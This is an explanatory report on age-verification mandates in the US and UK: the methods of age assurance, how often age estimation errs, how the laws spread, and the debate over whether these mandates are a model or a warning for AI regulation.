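# Age-verification mandates as a precedent for AI regulation

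## What is an age-verification mandate, and why does it reach adults?

An age-verification mandate is a law that requires an online service to establish how old its users are before showing them certain material or features. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Germany has had such a duty since 2002. The current American wave began with pornography sites in Louisiana in 2023, and legislators in several countries have since written similar duties for social media, app stores and AI chatbots. These laws protect minors, usually anyone under 18 but in some laws anyone under 16 or 13.

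People now also cite these laws when they argue about how governments should regulate AI. The laws are a recent example of lawmakers imposing a safety duty on technology companies, and that duty affected far more people than the laws protect. Some people see this as a warning, and others see it as a model. Judging either view requires knowing what the checks involve and why adults have to go through them.

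### The forms of age assurance

Legislators often use "age verification" for every kind of age check, which Arroyo (2026) calls confusing in *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID*. Age assurance is the umbrella term for any method of establishing a user's age or age range. ISO (2025), the international standards body, adopted it for the framework it published in December 2025. Age verification in the narrow sense means confirming age against a record, such as a government ID. Age estimation means judging age from a face, a voice or a pattern of behaviour, with a margin of error. The methods differ a good deal in what information the user gives up and who sees it.

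In an ID check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, or lets a phone read the document's chip, and often adds a selfie or short video to show that the document is theirs. Most services hire an outside firm to run the check and send them the result. The firm sees the whole document, and often the user's face, although it only needs to know whether the user is old enough. Because the check happens when the user tries to enter a site, the firm typically also learns which site it is.

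A user can instead show their age through an account they already have elsewhere. Lueks and colleagues describe a person logging in to a bank, a mobile operator or a government agency, which checks the birth date it already holds and tells the service whether the person is old enough. The user discloses little new information, but the bank may learn that its customer was trying to visit a gambling site, and a badly designed system may send the service a name or full birth date when a yes would be enough. According to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, the age-check industry calls linking such an account "inference". Lueks and colleagues count it as verification, because the bank once saw an official document, and use "inference" only for guesses based on behaviour.

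Estimating age from a face requires only a camera. The user supplies an image or video, and the firm that runs the software sees it unless the software runs on the user's own device. Estimating age from behaviour requires nothing new from the user, who may not notice it. The service analyses data it already holds, such as searches, posts or conversations. Meta, for instance, might treat a comment wishing a user a happy 15th birthday as a reason to move the account to its teen settings, and OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users from how they use the chatbot. Some estimators also check where else online an email address has appeared.

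The last form is the age signal, an age range that a device or app store passes to an app without the birth date. Apple's version starts from a birth date that someone, ideally a parent, enters when setting up the device, while Google draws on data it already has. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect in 2027, will require operating system makers to ask for an age bracket at setup and send it to apps. Apple or Google then holds the age, and the app's maker receives only a bracket, with no way to tell whether it is true.

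### From a ticked box to a real check

For more than two decades, the main American rule on children's ages online required much less than this. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has applied a rule under it since 2000. A company must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. This requirement applies to services directed at children, and to general-audience services only when the operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13.

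The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, a guide for businesses, explains that general-audience sites don't have to investigate their users' ages. An operator gains actual knowledge of a user's age when it asks for and receives information that reveals it, such as a birth year or the answer to "What grade are you in?" A ten-year-old who entered a false birth year or ticked a box to confirm being over 13 therefore gave the company no such knowledge. The company could then treat the child as a teenager or an adult, which Transformer calls a massive loophole.

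The FTC did regulate how companies asked users their age, though the measures it called for did not verify the answers. Under its guidance, according to the law firm ZwillGen, companies should use a neutral screen, such as one where users type in their month and year of birth, and should not pre-fill a date that encourages a lie. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Federal Trade Commission Updates to the COPPA FAQs* explains that companies must also stop children from going back and entering an older age, for example by using a cookie.

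The rule also gave companies a reason not to check users' ages too closely, since a company that learned a user was eleven took on new duties. A better check could itself violate the rule, because scanning a child's face means collecting personal information before a parent has agreed. The FTC addressed this second problem in a February 2026 policy statement on COPPA, saying it would not act against general or mixed-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine age, so long as they use it for nothing else, delete it promptly and meet several other conditions. This policy encourages stronger checks but does not require them.

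The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 440* (2022) took effect on January 1, 2023. According to Liu and Scheffler's *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), it made Louisiana the first US state to require pornography websites to do more than take a user's word for their age. The act applies to commercial sites where more than a third of the material is "harmful to minors", which it defines in terms of sexual content without serious value for minors. These sites must use "reasonable age verification methods". A visitor can present a digitised identity card or use a commercial system that relies on government ID or on "transactional data", which includes mortgage, education and employment records. The state's LA Wallet app is one of several accepted methods, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *Louisiana Age Verification requirements* (2023).

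The act relies on private lawsuits rather than a regulator. Individuals can sue a site for damages that result from a minor's access, and can also sue if the site or its verifier knowingly keeps their identifying information after letting them in. Under COPPA, a general-audience company that did not know its visitors' ages had been mostly safe, but a pornography site in Louisiana could now be sued if it made no effort to find out. Liu and Scheffler count 25 states with active age-verification laws as of January 2026, 16 of which expressly accept a traditional ID document.

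### Why a rule about minors binds everyone

Act 440 defines a minor as anyone under 18, but the duty to check covers "individuals attempting to access the material", which means every visitor. An ordinary browser request doesn't show whether it comes from a man of forty or his teenage daughter, so a company has to assess both to turn the daughter away. Arroyo makes the same point about restrictions on young users in general, saying that services first have to work out the age of all their users. This is a platform-wide duty, a legal obligation that a service can meet only by acting on all its users and not just those the law protects.

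A company can avoid assessing anyone's age by giving every user the minors' version of its service. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of data protection standards for services that children are likely to use, lets companies either treat all users as children or find a reliable way to tell children from adults. The FTC holds that sites aimed primarily at children must treat every user as a child. This makes little difference to a cartoon site, but a pornography site has no minors' version to offer, and a social network or general-purpose chatbot would have to withhold from adults whatever the law denies to children. The rule therefore affects adults either way, through an age check or a reduced service.

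Lighter methods require each adult to give up less, but they affect just as many adults. Estimating age from behaviour involves analysing every account. California's age signal means that apps don't each have to check ages, but only because the operating system requests the main user's age on every new device.

Parental controls are an exception. A parent who sets up a child's phone can restrict it directly, and no other adult has to do anything. Lueks and colleagues rate this approach as highly effective where parents use it, and note that it can also stop a child from installing apps that get around other checks. But many parents do not use it, and one survey they cite found that fewer than half made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. To protect the remaining children, a legislature has to place the duty on the service, which affects all of its users, including adults.

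American courts have long recognised this burden on adults, but have changed their minds about how much it matters. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because no workable technology then existed to check ages widely while still letting adults through. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law much like Louisiana's by six votes to three. Liu and Scheffler report that the majority treated the burden on adults as legally "incidental" to the aim of shielding children. Every adult visitor to a covered site in Texas still has to prove their age. *Laws to Protect Children* (2026), a set of slides on the FTC's website, says that as of January 2026 it was unsettled whether the same reasoning covers material that is not obscene for minors, which includes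 most material on social media.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong

Many services try to spare adults the ID check by estimating age first and requiring proof only from users who look young. The number of adults spared depends on how often the estimate mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults, and on how many users are minors.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are minors. Its age-estimation software flags 90% of the minors for an ID check and wrongly flags 10% of the adults. The software is right about 90% of each group, but it flags 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the 180 people who must show ID are adults. The other 10 minors pass as adults. The software assesses the age of all 1,000 users, including the 810 adults who are never asked for ID.

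Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, flagging 10% of adults sends as many people for ID as flagging 90% of minors. If m is the share of users who are minors, d the share of minors the estimator flags and f the share of adults it flags, then adults make up f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + dm] of those sent for ID. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors and the error rates stayed the same, the estimator would flag 18 minors and 98 adults, so 84% of the people sent for ID would be adults.

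A company can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The table shows two other settings for the same 100 minors and 900 adults, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors who get through | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 70 | 30 | 27 | 28% |
| Original | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Stricter | 98 | 2 | 270 | 73% |

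Going from the original threshold to the stricter one stops eight more minors and sends 180 more adults for ID.

Tests on real faces show the same pattern. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested dozens of algorithms for the US standards agency NIST and updated their results in August 2025. They used a pass mark well above the legal age as a safety margin. With a pass mark of 25, for example, the software passes anyone it estimates to be at least 25, and everyone else needs another form of proof. With a legal age of 18 and that pass mark, one of the most accurate algorithms, from the company Regula, wrongly passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds in photographs from immigration offices. Raising the mark to 28 cut that to 0.5%, but it also raised the share of 20-year-olds who would need further proof from 88% to about 97%. The margin mostly burdens young adults,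 and older people will seldom notice it.

Results also vary widely between products. The weakest algorithm in the same test passed 52% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. The best algorithms are still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate of minors passed at that threshold was 1.7% in May 2026. It also reports that a new algorithm from Entrust had a false negative rate of 6% for women and 12.8% for men, among the lowest yet. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026) defines a false negative as a person over the threshold age whom the software classes as under it. The 10% in the invented example is therefore a reasonable assumption, though the figure depends heavily on how close the tested adults are to the threshold.

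When age-estimation software mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult usually has to correct the error through the kind of check that estimation was meant to avoid. Adults misclassified by OpenAI's software, for example, can send a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification firm.

### Rules about users and rules about developers

Some proposed AI rules work the same way because they govern who may use a product. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would require companies to put chatbot users through a "reasonable age verification process". This duty would cover the whole platform, so the arithmetic above applies to it unchanged.

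Other AI rules require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report the results, or withhold the model if it fails. These rules usually apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Such a company can run its tests and file its reports without knowing any user's age or name, because it only has to examine the model.

Legislators often consider rules about products and rules about users together. Transformer's list of possible ways to protect children from chatbots includes age limits, pre-deployment testing, disclosures about frontier models and a ban on chatbots that pose as mental health professionals. The ban would change the product for everyone without requiring anyone to show ID. A duty to withhold a model is harder to classify, because if a regulator let a developer release a powerful model only to approved customers,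 the developer would have to check who each customer was, and the rule would then apply to users as well as models.

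## Who compares age checks with AI regulation, and what do they claim?

Critics who cite age checks as a warning about AI rules tend to treat three separate arguments as one: that lawmakers are applying to chatbots a remedy that failed on social media, that governments will take a check built for one purpose and use it for many others, and that large technology companies back safety rules that suit them. Someone can accept one of these and reject the rest, since age checks might work well and still spread to other uses, or fail without making any company richer. Supporters of AI regulation cite the same history, and some of them also think age checks are a mistake.

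### A remedy copied from social media

Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American technology policy think tank. Ambrose argues that age verification and outright bans on social media cut children off from its benefits without addressing its risks, and that many of the nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures rely on the same tools even though chatbots are very different products. Ambrose concludes that these bills would fail children again and, at a minimum, inconvenience adults.

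Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for chatbot rules, and supports requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. ITIF wants Congress to require a "child flag" instead of age checks for everyone. A parent would turn the flag on in a device's settings, the device would signal to apps and websites that the user is underage, and services with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to do or disclose anything. But the flag would protect only children whose parents turned it on, and many parents don't use existing parental controls.

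In *Age Verification Comes for Artificial Intelligence*, the Pelican Institute, a Louisiana think tank, calls age verification the default strategy of many policymakers worried about young people. It objects to two Senate bills, the CHAT Act and the GUARD Act, arguing that parents can already link their accounts to their children's with tools from OpenAI and Meta, so a mandate would add costs and privacy risks for little gain. This argument would hold even if age checks had worked on social media, but only if enough parents use the voluntary tools, and the institute gives no figures on that.

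*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, criticizes the design of age-check laws more than their record. It points out that existing laws assume a library of material that someone can classify in advance. A chatbot generates its answers as the user types, so there is no fixed collection to which a threshold like Louisiana's one-third could apply. On this view, age checks could work perfectly on pornography sites and still suit chatbots badly. The objection is weaker against a law that covers a type of product, such as companion chatbots, and sets no threshold for content.

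In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a commentary for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots have weaker free-speech protection than social media because they are not "modern public squares." Thayer concludes that legislatures have a strong basis for requiring age verification, and cites the *Paxton* ruling on Texas's pornography law in support. On this argument, the difference that Ambrose treats as a reason not to transfer the rule to chatbots makes the transfer easier to defend in court.

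### A check that spreads

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes all mandatory age checks, partly because it expects governments to extend them. Buckley (2026), writing for EFF, argues that even a narrow first law is dangerous because it gives the government legal authority and creates the systems that collect and verify users' data, and lawmakers will then apply both to more and more lawful speech. Buckley recalls that supporters of the early laws insisted they were aiming only at adult content, and says EFF's predictions "came true" when legislators in Massachusetts, Idaho, California and other states proposed to ban young people from social media entirely.

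EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* also counts some laws as "implicit" age-check mandates, although they either don't mention age checks or say they don't require them. EFF argues that a company liable for showing minors certain material faces the same choice between checking everyone and restricting everyone.

Other critics describe different kinds of widening:

- **New targets.** Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, says that Australia's online safety regulator has gone from checking pornography sites' age gates to treating VPN use as a compliance problem.
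- **Older users.** EFF objects that the CHATBOT Act, another Senate bill, would extend COPPA's parental-consent requirement to older teenagers.
- **Broad drafting.** Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, warns that a seemingly narrow chatbot bill would require ID checks by internet service providers and by anyone who runs a blog with a comment section.

The bill in the Reason example is broad from the start, so the example doesn't depend on a slippery slope. Legislators can also narrow a bill that is too broad. Ambrose notes that the original CHAT Act was ostensibly about AI companions but would have covered ChatGPT, Siri and Amazon's Echo. Its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted, introduced a new version in July 2026 that separates chatbots into tiers and lets users report their own ages. So Buckley's word "inevitably" is too strong, at least for bills still under debate.

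It is harder to show that the early laws caused the later ones, because the same public worry about children could have produced both. EFF's argument needs evidence that legislators chose the later checks because the legal authority or the technology already existed. Thayer's commentary provides a little evidence about legal authority, since it uses a ruling about pornography to justify age checks for chatbots.

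### Rules that suit large companies

Mike Masnick has argued for years that large technology companies welcome child-safety laws. In Techdirt's *Meta Won’t Fight Online Kid Safety Regulations* (2024), he wrote that Meta was happy with internet regulation because it kept down competitors. He returned to the theme in Techdirt's *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (2026), on the company's settlement with 52 state and local attorneys general. He reasons that big companies can afford to comply with safety laws but the cost would ruin small ones, so when a big company endorses such a law, he infers that it wants protection from rivals.

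Techdirt's *OpenAI’s KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for endorsing the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would make online services responsible for preventing harm to minors through their design. Masnick suggests OpenAI had three motives: to burden competitors, to win good publicity after lawsuits over suicides, and to support a bill aimed mainly at social media in exchange for the removal of bills aimed at AI.

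These motives don't fit together very well. Masnick says KOSA would have little direct effect on OpenAI's business, but as a reader pointed out in the comments, a law with little effect on AI companies can't do much to keep new ones out. The political trade is more plausible, though still a guess. OpenAI's own statement called for AI-specific rules alongside KOSA. In any case, a company's motives don't show whether a law works, because a self-interested company can support a good law.

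### The argument over frontier developers

The same charge now comes up in debates about the most capable AI models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused the frontier developer Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). A year later some critics of the AI industry made a similar complaint. Noah (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026) wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

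Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws. The company had been circulating a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke. With thresholds that high, the danger seems to be a law too weak to restrain the company that proposed it. Masnick worries instead about laws so demanding that only large companies can comply. Both problems are called regulatory capture, but they need opposite remedies.

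Alexander (2026), who takes AI risk seriously, replies to the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He shows that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to win favourable laws, but they may still shape particular bills to suit themselves.

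*Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne 2026) makes the most explicit comparison from late 2026, though it concerns online-safety oversight in general, which includes age checks. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against foreign internet regulators, opposes frontier rules. He is replying to Amodei's September 2026 proposal that frontier developers give outside evaluators employee-like access to verify the companies' safety commitments. Byrne argues that social media already had outside safety bodies, and that they became instruments of censorship. His main example is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising initiative that closed in 2024. The House Judiciary Committee accused it of working with regulators to pressure Twitter over what users could post. Byrne expects evaluators with deeper access to do no better, and adds that writing software is generally protected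 speech in the United States.

The example fits only loosely. The alliance's alleged power came from advertisers' money, and it used that power to influence what people could post. Amodei's evaluators would examine how a company trains and tests its models. It is reasonable to worry that they might come to influence what the models say, but the history of an advertising group is weak evidence that they would.

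### Child safety as an opening for wider rules

Supporters of regulation often draw a different lesson from social media, that governments acted too late. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) makes this comparison, describing how policy lagged behind the platforms' growth despite mounting evidence of harm. This lesson and ITIF's can both be true, since a government can act late and then choose a bad remedy.

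Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, thinks concern for children helps AI policy more broadly. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, he says this concern "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where the talk had been about winning a race against China. According to polls cited in the article, 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78% of people in the UK want safety checks on AI products before children can use them.

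Weiss wants companies to test AI products before release, as manufacturers test car seats. Common Sense Media lobbied for a California bill, AB 1064, whose original version would have required model makers to have their products audited for safety. Legislators weakened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weakened bill, saying it was so broad that it might unintentionally ban minors from using the products at all. Weiss also strongly supports age assurance, which he calls the linchpin of most regulation concerning children. Many critics of age checks would accept testing without them.

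Weiss thinks that testing could also help with dangers such as the use of AI to build biological weapons. Testing whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm doesn't show whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen, but the legal duty to test before release might carry over, along with auditors who know how to do it. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, gives a more immediate reason for broad rules in the same article. She says adults are just as vulnerable as children to a chatbot's flattery and persuasion, so designing chatbots without these features would benefit everyone.

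Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, told Transformer that federal law should ideally require frontier companies to be transparent about how well their safety and security practices work and to submit to audits, with risks to children handled inside that framework. He is glad that policymakers take child safety seriously. But while Weiss expects rules for children to lead towards general ones, Brundage worries that they will accumulate into a patchwork of laws that target different risks in different ways. The large number of state chatbot bills gives his worry some support.

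### Leicht's case against narrow fixes

Anton Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, agrees with Weiss that child safety is an opportunity but argues that age checks would waste it. The essay responds to events that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) describes. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged it. On September 16 OpenAI said it was adding parental controls and building a system to predict users' ages.

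Leicht argues that lawmakers make AI policy at "flashpoints", when an abstract debate meets a harm that voters care about. Harm to children is among the strongest of these. Leicht expects that lawmakers will be tempted to respond with age limits and special modes for minors, and that developers will encourage them because a narrow fix ends the pressure for regulation.

He then argues that the narrow fix will not protect children, for several reasons:

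- Children get around the checks by lying, opening new accounts or pestering their parents for an adult one.
- Others move to less responsible services, as he says happened with pornography in Louisiana, and the same could happen with less careful chatbots.
- Versions made for children may get less attention from the company than its main product. Leicht cites unsettling videos on YouTube Kids, and adds that the label reassures parents, who then stop watching closely.
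- Checks strict enough to prevent all this would intrude so far on privacy that the public would turn against them.

According to Leicht, a weak rule does shift blame away from companies. Once a company has an approved age check, it can answer any tragedy by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. The company then has less reason to make the chatbot itself safer.

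The last step in Leicht's argument is political. He thinks the suicides point to the larger problem of how to govern very persuasive machines that more and more people rely on for decisions. Removing the most shocking cases from view, he argues, would leave that problem unsolved and reduce the public attention needed to solve it. He saw an unusually good moment for broader rules because AI had not yet become a fixed partisan issue when he wrote. He favours a system in which legislators set safety goals and license private regulators to work out how companies should meet them. He doesn't claim to know what the final policy should be, but he wants to avoid tests that companies can easily game and rules tied to today's chatbots.

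Parts of this are overstated. Leicht says Louisiana banned access to pornography, but the state only required sites to check ages. His claim that age limits have failed on every platform compelled to try them goes well beyond his examples. The claim about political will is the most original and has the least evidence. In 2025 California enacted both SB 53, on frontier models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, so a legislature can do both. But SB 53 came about two weeks earlier, so California doesn't show what happens after a narrow law has passed. Anthropic's federal bill a year later suggests that the opportunity lasted longer than Leicht feared.

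### Ball's case for a modest law

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, recommends nearly the opposite in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*. He thinks a prudent law would require large AI companies to verify or detect users' ages, limit what their models show minors and offer parental controls. Lawsuits have already pushed OpenAI to do these things voluntarily, and a law would require the same of companies that ignore the threat of being sued.

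Ball expects some children to get around such a law by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on websites hosted abroad. In his example, a parent uses ChatGPT's controls to stop it from doing a child's homework, so the child uses a foreign service with few safeguards instead. Ball admits that the law would have made things worse for that family. He still supports it, arguing that every law has tradeoffs and that legislators should know what they are accepting. He does not estimate how many children would switch, so it is hard to judge whether the tradeoff is a good one.

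Ball and Leicht therefore agree about much of what children will do. They differ on how a mandate would affect lawsuits. Ball sees the mandate as a minimum standard that supplements lawsuits, while Leicht expects it to give companies a defence against them. A legislature could partly resolve this by stating that compliance does not protect a company from being sued. They also differ on using child safety to pursue larger goals. Ball complains about political actors who use it to start a wider fight against AI. Leicht doesn't want to fight AI, but he does want to use child safety to get broader rules.

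### Which claims evidence can test

Several of these arguments contain predictions that the record of age checks could support or undermine.

| Prediction | Made by | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Children will get around age checks or move elsewhere | Leicht; Ball in part | A fall in minors' total use, including of services that don't check |
| Narrow checks lead to wider ones | Buckley | Governments that adopted narrow checks and stopped there |
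| Safety laws protect large companies from rivals | Techdirt | Small competitors doing as well after such a law as before |
| A narrow law uses up support for broader rules | Leicht | Legislatures that pass a child-safety law and then pass frontier rules |

Weiss's expectation is close to the reverse of the last prediction, and the same evidence would bear on both.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. EFF holds that nobody should have to hand over sensitive personal information to read lawful speech, so in its view even a perfectly effective check would be wrong. ITIF and the Pelican Institute want parents to decide what a child may use, while Weiss wants a product to be shown to be safe before any child uses it. Ball's word "prudent" combines a forecast of how children will behave with a judgement about how much harm to some of them is acceptable to protect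 others.

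## How did age checks spread beyond pornography sites?

At the start of 2023, only one American state required pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. By December 2026 about half the states did, Britain required checks on social networks as well, and New York and California were weeks away from requiring them for social media feeds. EFF had predicted this kind of spread, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the early laws caused the later ones. To judge whether they did, it helps to know which legislatures acted, in what order, and what other pressures they faced.

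### Pornography and social media laws

Other states quickly copied Louisiana. EFF lists nine whose pornography laws took effect in 2025, from South Carolina and Florida on January 1 to Missouri on November 30. State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*, a tracker on a privacy website, counted 27 states with such laws in November 2026. Liu and Scheffler had counted 25 in January, so the pace seems to have slowed.

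Legislators took up social media at almost the same time as pornography. In 2023, Alabama Daily News' *Alabama lawmaker hoping to limit minors’ social media access in schools* reported that 35 states had legislation on minors and social media that year, and that 11 had enacted bills or resolutions. A federal judge blocked an Arkansas law requiring parental consent for minors to use social media, and courts later blocked many other states' laws. Engadget's *The year age verification laws came for the open internet* counted 16 states with age-based restrictions or parental-control rules for social media in December 2025, with the status of six of those laws uncertain because of court challenges. Some later rulings have favored the states. Mullin's *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access* (2026) reports that in October 2026 federal appeals courts allowed Florida and Georgia to enforce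 laws that keep some young people off social media and require others to get a parent's permission.

The laws about to take effect in New York and California restrict features of a service more than access to it. New York's SAFE for Kids Act passed in 2024 and takes effect on January 25, 2027. According to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026), New Yorkers who are under 18, or who haven't confirmed their age, will see posts only from accounts they follow or select, in a set sequence such as chronological order. They will get no notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. A parent can lift both limits. California's SB 976 also lets parents consent for users under 18, while the state's AB 1709 denies such features to users under 16 even with parental consent. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) gives January 1, 2027 as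 the start date for both California laws.

These laws affect many more adults than Louisiana's did, but an adult who refuses the check loses much less. New Yorkers who won't prove their age to a social network keep their accounts but lose the algorithmic feed and late-night notifications, whereas Louisiana visitors who refuse can't enter a pornography site at all.

New York's attorney general issued detailed rules for these checks on July 28, 2026. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* explains that a platform that accepts government ID must generally offer another method. If every method gives an inconclusive result, the platform may presume that the user is an adult unless it otherwise knows that the user is a minor. The rules limit how often a method may pass minors as adults, but not how often it may mistake adults for minors. The institute warns that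 this encourages companies to choose methods that turn adults away. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, such a rule would push a company towards the stricter threshold.

### App stores and operating systems

In 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws that put the duty to check ages on app stores instead of individual websites. A later Alabama bill of this kind, HB161, would make app stores verify each user's age and link a minor's account to a parent's, so that a child couldn't download an app without an adult's permission (Alabama Daily News, *Alabama House could vote soon to require age verification in app stores*). A single check would cover every app in the store. EFF objects that such laws therefore burden access to far more than sexual material.

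All three states' laws were due to take effect in 2026. A technology trade group and a student organisation sued over the Texas law on free-speech grounds. Alabama Political Reporter's *HB161 advances amid debate over child online safety enforcement* (2026) reported in February that the Texas and Utah laws were both before federal courts, and described the Texas law as similar to HB161.

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, moves responsibility for age checks to the operating system but sets a weaker requirement, since it relies on the age someone enters at setup. App developers must request the resulting age signal when someone downloads and opens their app. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, along with the state's two social media laws.

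### Britain's two attempts

Britain first tried to require age checks only on commercial pornography sites, through the Digital Economy Act 2017. Ministers postponed the start several times and abandoned the scheme in October 2019, saying they would pursue the same aim through broader legislation on online harms. That legislation became the Online Safety Act 2023, and its age checks began in July 2025.

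The act covers pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it applies to social networks and forums as well as dedicated sites. A service that allows such material must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

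In practice the checks reach further than that list. Engadget found that Spotify was asking some British users to prove their age for messaging and for music videos tagged 18+, and that Xbox planned to check its account holders. Reddit users reported losing access to forums on menstruation, news and addiction recovery, which carried Reddit's "NSFW" (not safe for work) label but did not host pornography. The companies are probably responsible for at least some of this overreach, since using an existing label is easier than sorting material by the terms of the act.

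### Other goods, and VPNs

Some age-verification bills have little to do with online content. EFF describes three from early 2025: a California bill on skin creams containing vitamin A or alpha hydroxy acids, a New York bill that would make dating services verify users' age, identity and location, and a Washington State bill to restrict diet pills to adults. EFF presents them as part of the same trend, but the skin cream and diet pill bills look more like age limits on alcohol. A ban on selling a product to minors has always required some check on the buyer, and shops were checking customers' ages long before Louisiana passed its law on pornography sites.

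The proposals on VPNs are much more closely connected to the earlier laws. Legislators in Wisconsin and Michigan proposed limits on VPNs to stop people using them to get past age checks. The Wisconsin proposal would have required sites with "harmful" content to block VPN users. Gioino (2026) reports in *Lawmakers say they're protecting kids* that Britain's House of Lords voted to make VPN providers check ages themselves and to bar minors from using their services, though a vote in one chamber is not enough to make this law.

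### The Meta settlement

Age checks can also spread without a new statute. On August 26, 2026, Meta settled claims that Facebook and Instagram were addictive and dangerous to children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories joined the settlement. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

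Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the terms, most of which last ten years. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. The apps are also blocked by default for these users between midnight and 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt from both restrictions. Meta has to know who is under 18 to apply these limits, so it also agreed to strengthen the software that looks for teenagers who have entered an adult's birth date.

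The states in the Meta settlement receive about 30% of the money, roughly $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt age assurance, a night-time block and a one-hour daily limit, and make matching payments. Every participating state therefore has a financial reason to want age checks at two companies outside the settlement. The settlement may also encourage legislation. *$17 billion Meta settlement lands in hotbed of debate* (Smith and Lisinski, 2026) reports that it intensified an existing debate in Massachusetts about permanent restrictions.

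The table sorts these rules by how far each had got.

| Status in early December 2026 | Rules |
|---|---|
| In force or binding | Pornography checks in about half of US states; the UK's Online Safety Act; the Meta settlement |
| Enforceable after appeals rulings in October 2026 | Social media laws in Florida and Georgia |
| Due to start in January 2027 | New York's SAFE for Kids Act; California's SB 976, AB 1709 and AB 1043 |
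| Enacted with a 2026 start date | App-store laws in Utah and Texas (both in federal court in February 2026) and Louisiana |
| Halted by a judge in 2023 | Arkansas's parental-consent law for social media |
| Proposals | Skin cream, dating services and diet pills (2025 bills); VPN limits in Wisconsin, Michigan and the UK |

### The Alabama plan

The most direct evidence that anyone planned the sequence comes from Ben Robbins, a Republican in Alabama's House of Representatives. Robbins said he expected a social media bill to be harder to pass, so he planned to "Take first one bite at it through pornography" and return to social media in the next session. Anna Barrett of the Alabama Reflector quoted the remark in her report on a February 2025 committee hearing, which Route Fifty republished as *Alabama House bills would limit social media access for minors* (2025). EFF quotes Robbins to show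 that legislators chose pornography as an easy way to introduce age verification.

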